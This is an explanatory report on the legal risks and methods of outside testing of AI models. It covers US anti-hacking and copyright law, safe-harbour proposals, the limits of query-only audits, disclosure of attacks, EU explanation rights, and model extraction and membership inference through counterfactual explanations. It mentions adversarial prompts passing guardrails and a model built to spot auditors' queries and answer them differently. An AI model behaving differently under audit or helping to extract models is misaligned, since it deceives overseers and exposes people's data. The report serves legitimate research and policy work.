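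Researchers who probed models by query in the United States might have feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, with sentences of up to ten years. If violating a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, a query that the terms forbade could be a crime. Kumar, Penney and colleagues warned in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) that courts disagreed about this, so some attacks on models might be lawful in one part of the country and unlawful in another.

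The US Supreme Court settled part of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. By six votes to three, the Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. It adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer system, and the reason for entering does not matter. The majority said the government's reading would criminalise any employee who sent a personal email from a work computer. In dissent, Justice Thomas compared the sergeant to a valet who takes a customer's car for a joyride.

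Under this test, a tester who sends a classifier 300 altered images from a valid account has probably gone through an open gate. But in a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too.

A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington had considered whether breaching a website's terms of service is a crime. Two computer scientists planned to create fictitious job seekers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms ranked candidates differently by race or gender. The sites' terms prohibited false information. The court concluded that the plan was not a crime, because a user lacks authorisation only after bypassing a barrier that checks who the user is, such as a password. It reasoned that terms of service are long and change often, and that enforcing them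 through criminal law would let each website owner decide what counts as a crime.

The *Sandvig* ruling does not bind other courts, and the district court noted that violating terms of service may still lead to civil liability. For example, hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won early rulings under the CFAA, but in 2022 a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Testers who continue after a ban take a further risk, as the *Sandvig* court also quoted an appeals court's view that a person can violate the CFAA once a company has explicitly revoked permission.

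Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Searching for adversarial examples in a malware detector fits this definition well. Testing whether a loan model treats women differently may not, because unfairness is not obviously a security flaw. The policy does not prevent a company from suing.

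### The 2024 copyright rulemaking

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing generative AI for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The US Copyright Office advised against the exemption in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian agreed in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2024).

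The refusal was less of a defeat than it seems, because the Copyright Office concluded that the research did not appear to violate section 1201 in the first place. It considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without authorisation. The Office applied this to researchers who open new accounts after a ban.
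- **Rate limits.** A tester who waits longer between queries is complying with the limit.
- **Guardrails.** An adversarial prompt goes through the same filters as any other prompt and does not disable them.

The same reasoning should apply to a zeroth-order search that submits ordinary image files through the ordinary interface, although the Office considered only online generative AI. The Office based its conclusions on a limited record, and a court could disagree. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, thought that some prompts could count as circumvention and supported an exemption.

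The Office identified the companies' control over their own services as the main obstacle. One team testing chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of its main study, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney, an image-generation service, banned a researcher who had reported that it reproduced copyrighted material. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund. An exemption from copyright law would not have restored any of these accounts.

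The Office also cited many studies of commercial chatbots that had met no apparent obstacles. This evidence is one-sided, because published papers omit research that people abandoned or never started. Longpre and colleagues report that fear of suspension delays and narrows such research, but their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so the size of the effect is unknown.

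### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for their research. The technical safe harbour is necessary because a promise not to sue doesn't prevent an automated system from closing an account after a few hundred similar queries.

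A company would still need to distinguish researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide which accounts to protect, or offering suspended researchers a transparent appeal. The first option would protect a search while it was running, but under the second, a suspension could interrupt the search for weeks until the appeal was decided.

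In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a system for sharing reports among affected companies. Sharing would be especially useful for adversarial examples, because an image that fools one company's filter may also fool another's.

Progress on protecting outside researchers has been slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Its chief legal officer told CyberScoop, a news site, that the safe harbour was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy. It can protect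 researchers only if the system's owner adopts it.

In late 2026, a US researcher who sends ordinary queries from a valid account faces a low risk of federal prosecution but has no general right to test a company's model. The company can close the account and may sue for breach of contract. Computer-misuse laws in other countries may be stricter.

### What queries can settle in an audit

Permission to send queries may not be enough for a good audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor with the weights can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. An auditor who also has training records and internal test results can work out where faults are likely and test for them directly. Queries reveal failures one at a time and give little information about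 their causes.

The experiments on image classifiers only partly support the claim that access to a model's weights allows stronger attacks. RayS, which uses only the predicted labels, nearly matched or beat the white-box attacks on all five defended networks that Chen and Gu tested. An auditor with enough queries may therefore lose little by not having the weights when testing robustness.

Random testing is much less effective at finding rare failures than common ones. If a model fails on one input in a million, an auditor who samples inputs at random needs about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A guided search may find one with fewer queries.

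The best argument for query-only audits is that they do not need the owner's help. A company whose hiring website discriminates has little reason to give investigators the model's weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Weights alone may not, because the service may also filter inputs, resize images or combine the model's output with other rules.

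The paper overstates its case in claiming that such audits are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The owner may replace the model the next day, or may have built it to detect the auditor's queries and answer them differently, as Slack and colleagues did. An auditor can make detection harder by submitting realistic records from ordinary accounts. But the hiring websites' terms in *Sandvig* prohibited this, so the dispute over permission affects the quality of audits as well as their legality.

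| Audit question | Can queries answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the system fail on this input? | Yes, and others can repeat the test while the model stays the same |
| How often does it fail on a given population of inputs? | Yes, within sampling error, if it treats the auditor like other users |
| Does changing only an applicant's gender change the decision? | Yes, for the applications tested |
| Does the model have no adversarial examples within a limit? | No, except for special designs such as randomised smoothing |
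| Why does it fail? | Only in part, because several mechanisms can produce the same answers |
| Did the owner know about the failure? | No, this requires documents or testimony |

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, and the model gives both members of every pair the same decision. The auditor can then be 95% confident that gender alone changes the decision for fewer than 0.3% of such applications. The result does not rule out indirect discrimination, since the model could still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women.

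Casper and colleagues suggest ways to provide deeper access without handing over the weights. For example, the owner could run the auditor's gradient computations on its own machines and return only the results. This would reduce the risk of theft, but the owner would still have to agree or be compelled by law. Until then, an audit report should state what access the auditor had, because "no failures in 10,000 queries" is a much weaker finding than "no failures with full access".

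### Whether to publish attack code

Anyone can download the code for many attacks that researchers use and run it against a live service. The main argument for publishing this code is that defenders need strong attacks to test their defences. For example, researchers could use AutoAttack to correct many inflated robustness figures because its code is public.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that the case for disclosing flaws, familiar from software security, may not apply to AI. When a researcher reveals a software bug, the vendor can write a patch and users can install it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made vendors about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. No patch exists for adversarial examples, and even the most robust models remain vulnerable to them, so an attack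 published today could remain useful for years.

Some flaws in AI services can be fixed. OpenAI and Google, for example, changed their interfaces in response to an attack by Carlini and colleagues. This case resembles a software bug, and private notice before publication clearly helped the defenders.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched incident reports and found no sign that published attacks have helped criminals, although successful attacks may go unnoticed. The known benefits of publishing attacks are also mostly in research, since better leaderboard scores do not prove that deployed systems have become safer.

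On balance, the case for publishing general attack methods is stronger than the case for withholding them. A competent programmer can rewrite a random search from a description in a paper, so withholding the code would barely slow a determined attacker but would make it harder for others to check defences. The case for publishing files that already fool a particular company's filter is weaker, because they let people without technical skill evade the filter immediately, and other researchers can usually check the method on an open model instead.

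Security researchers normally follow co-ordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately, giving the owner time to fix it, and then publishing. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero allows 90. These are conventions, not general legal duties. AI researchers have begun to adopt them, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, cites CERT's guide.

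Disclosure conventions need some adjustment for query attacks. A useful report would include the exact input files, the date and model version, the number of queries, and the number of failed attempts, which the owner needs to judge how common the problem is. When no complete fix exists, the owner could use the time before the deadline to add a query-history detector or send more cases to human reviewers. The researcher could then publish the method without the working input files.

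### Legal duties to explain decisions

A company may refuse to help an outside tester but still owe an explanation to someone it has rejected. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its judgment in case C-203/22 on what this right requires. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

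The Court of Justice held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The Court said that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, though the Court does not require one. Alice's explanation would probably meet this standard if the stated changes would reverse the decision.

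Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a related right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can apply when a loan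 officer makes the final choice. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

US credit law requires less detail. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Alice's lender could list her risk markers, the age of her accounts and her recent credit inquiry without giving any target values.

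### What explanations give away

A precise explanation can help an outsider copy the model. Suppose a lender uses a linear model with two features and tells an applicant at (1, 1) that the smallest change leading to approval would take her to (1.6, 1.8). The shortest path meets a flat boundary at right angles, so this explanation reveals the whole boundary, 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12. With 20 features, one exact explanation would still be enough. Someone who saw only the model's decisions would need to find about 20 boundary points, or around 200 queries at ten per binary search.

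Real models are rarely linear, and many explanations change only a few features, so each reveals less. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) attacked models trained on real datasets, using the counterfactuals as extra labelled examples to train copies. The copies agreed closely with the originals, even with few queries. This is plausible because a counterfactual usually lies near the decision boundary, where examples are most informative.

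Training on counterfactuals can also distort the copy. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a rescaled income above 0. An outsider learns that −1 leads to rejection and that its counterfactual, 0.01, leads to approval. If the copy places its threshold halfway between them, the threshold is about −0.5. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) fixed this by also requesting the counterfactual's own counterfactual. If that is −0.01, the copied threshold moves to 0.

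The second risk is that counterfactuals can reveal whose records were in the training data. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, measured the distance between a person's record and the counterfactual offered to them. Models often fit their training examples more confidently than new ones, so a large distance suggests that the person's record was in the training data. One of their attacks checks whether the distance exceeds a threshold, and a more elaborate one compares how likely the distance would be with and without the person's record in the data. They found significant privacy leakage on real and synthetic data.

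Suppose 100 of 1,000 people were in a hospital model's training data, and an attack flags 10% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900. It flags 19 people, 10 of whom were in the data. A flagged person's chance of having been a patient therefore rises from 10% to about 53%. The attack misses most patients, but it could still seriously harm the ones it identifies.

Withholding explanations would not remove either risk if outsiders can query the model freely. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump already find nearby boundary points, and in 2021 Choquette-Choo and colleagues used distances to the boundary to infer, from labels alone, whether a record was in the training data. Explanations mainly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, so they matter most where queries are scarce, as in lending, where each application takes time and may affect the applicant's credit record.

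An applicant who receives one explanation learns very little about a complicated model, which also protects the lender. An online tool that explains any hypothetical application lets an outsider collect thousands of explanations, but a lender can limit use of the tool and still give explanations to real applicants. The lender could also round the target values, provided that it rounds them towards the approval side of the boundary. If Alice needs a risk score of 72 and the lender tells her 70, she could reach 70 and still be refused.

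### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Attacks on confidentiality could include copying a model or identifying people in its training data. A credit-scoring company may therefore have to limit what its explanations reveal, even though its customers must give applicants useful explanations.

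Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not specify which attacks a provider must test. A query-history detector could count as a measure to detect attacks, even though it does not change which inputs fool the model. Adversarial training makes the model resist some of those inputs but can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones, which Article 15 also protects. Technical standards will have to set out how to balance robustness and accuracy. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III does not list ordinary content moderation, so a social network's image filter would usually fall outside Article 15.

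These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, which include credit scoring. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A rejected applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR.
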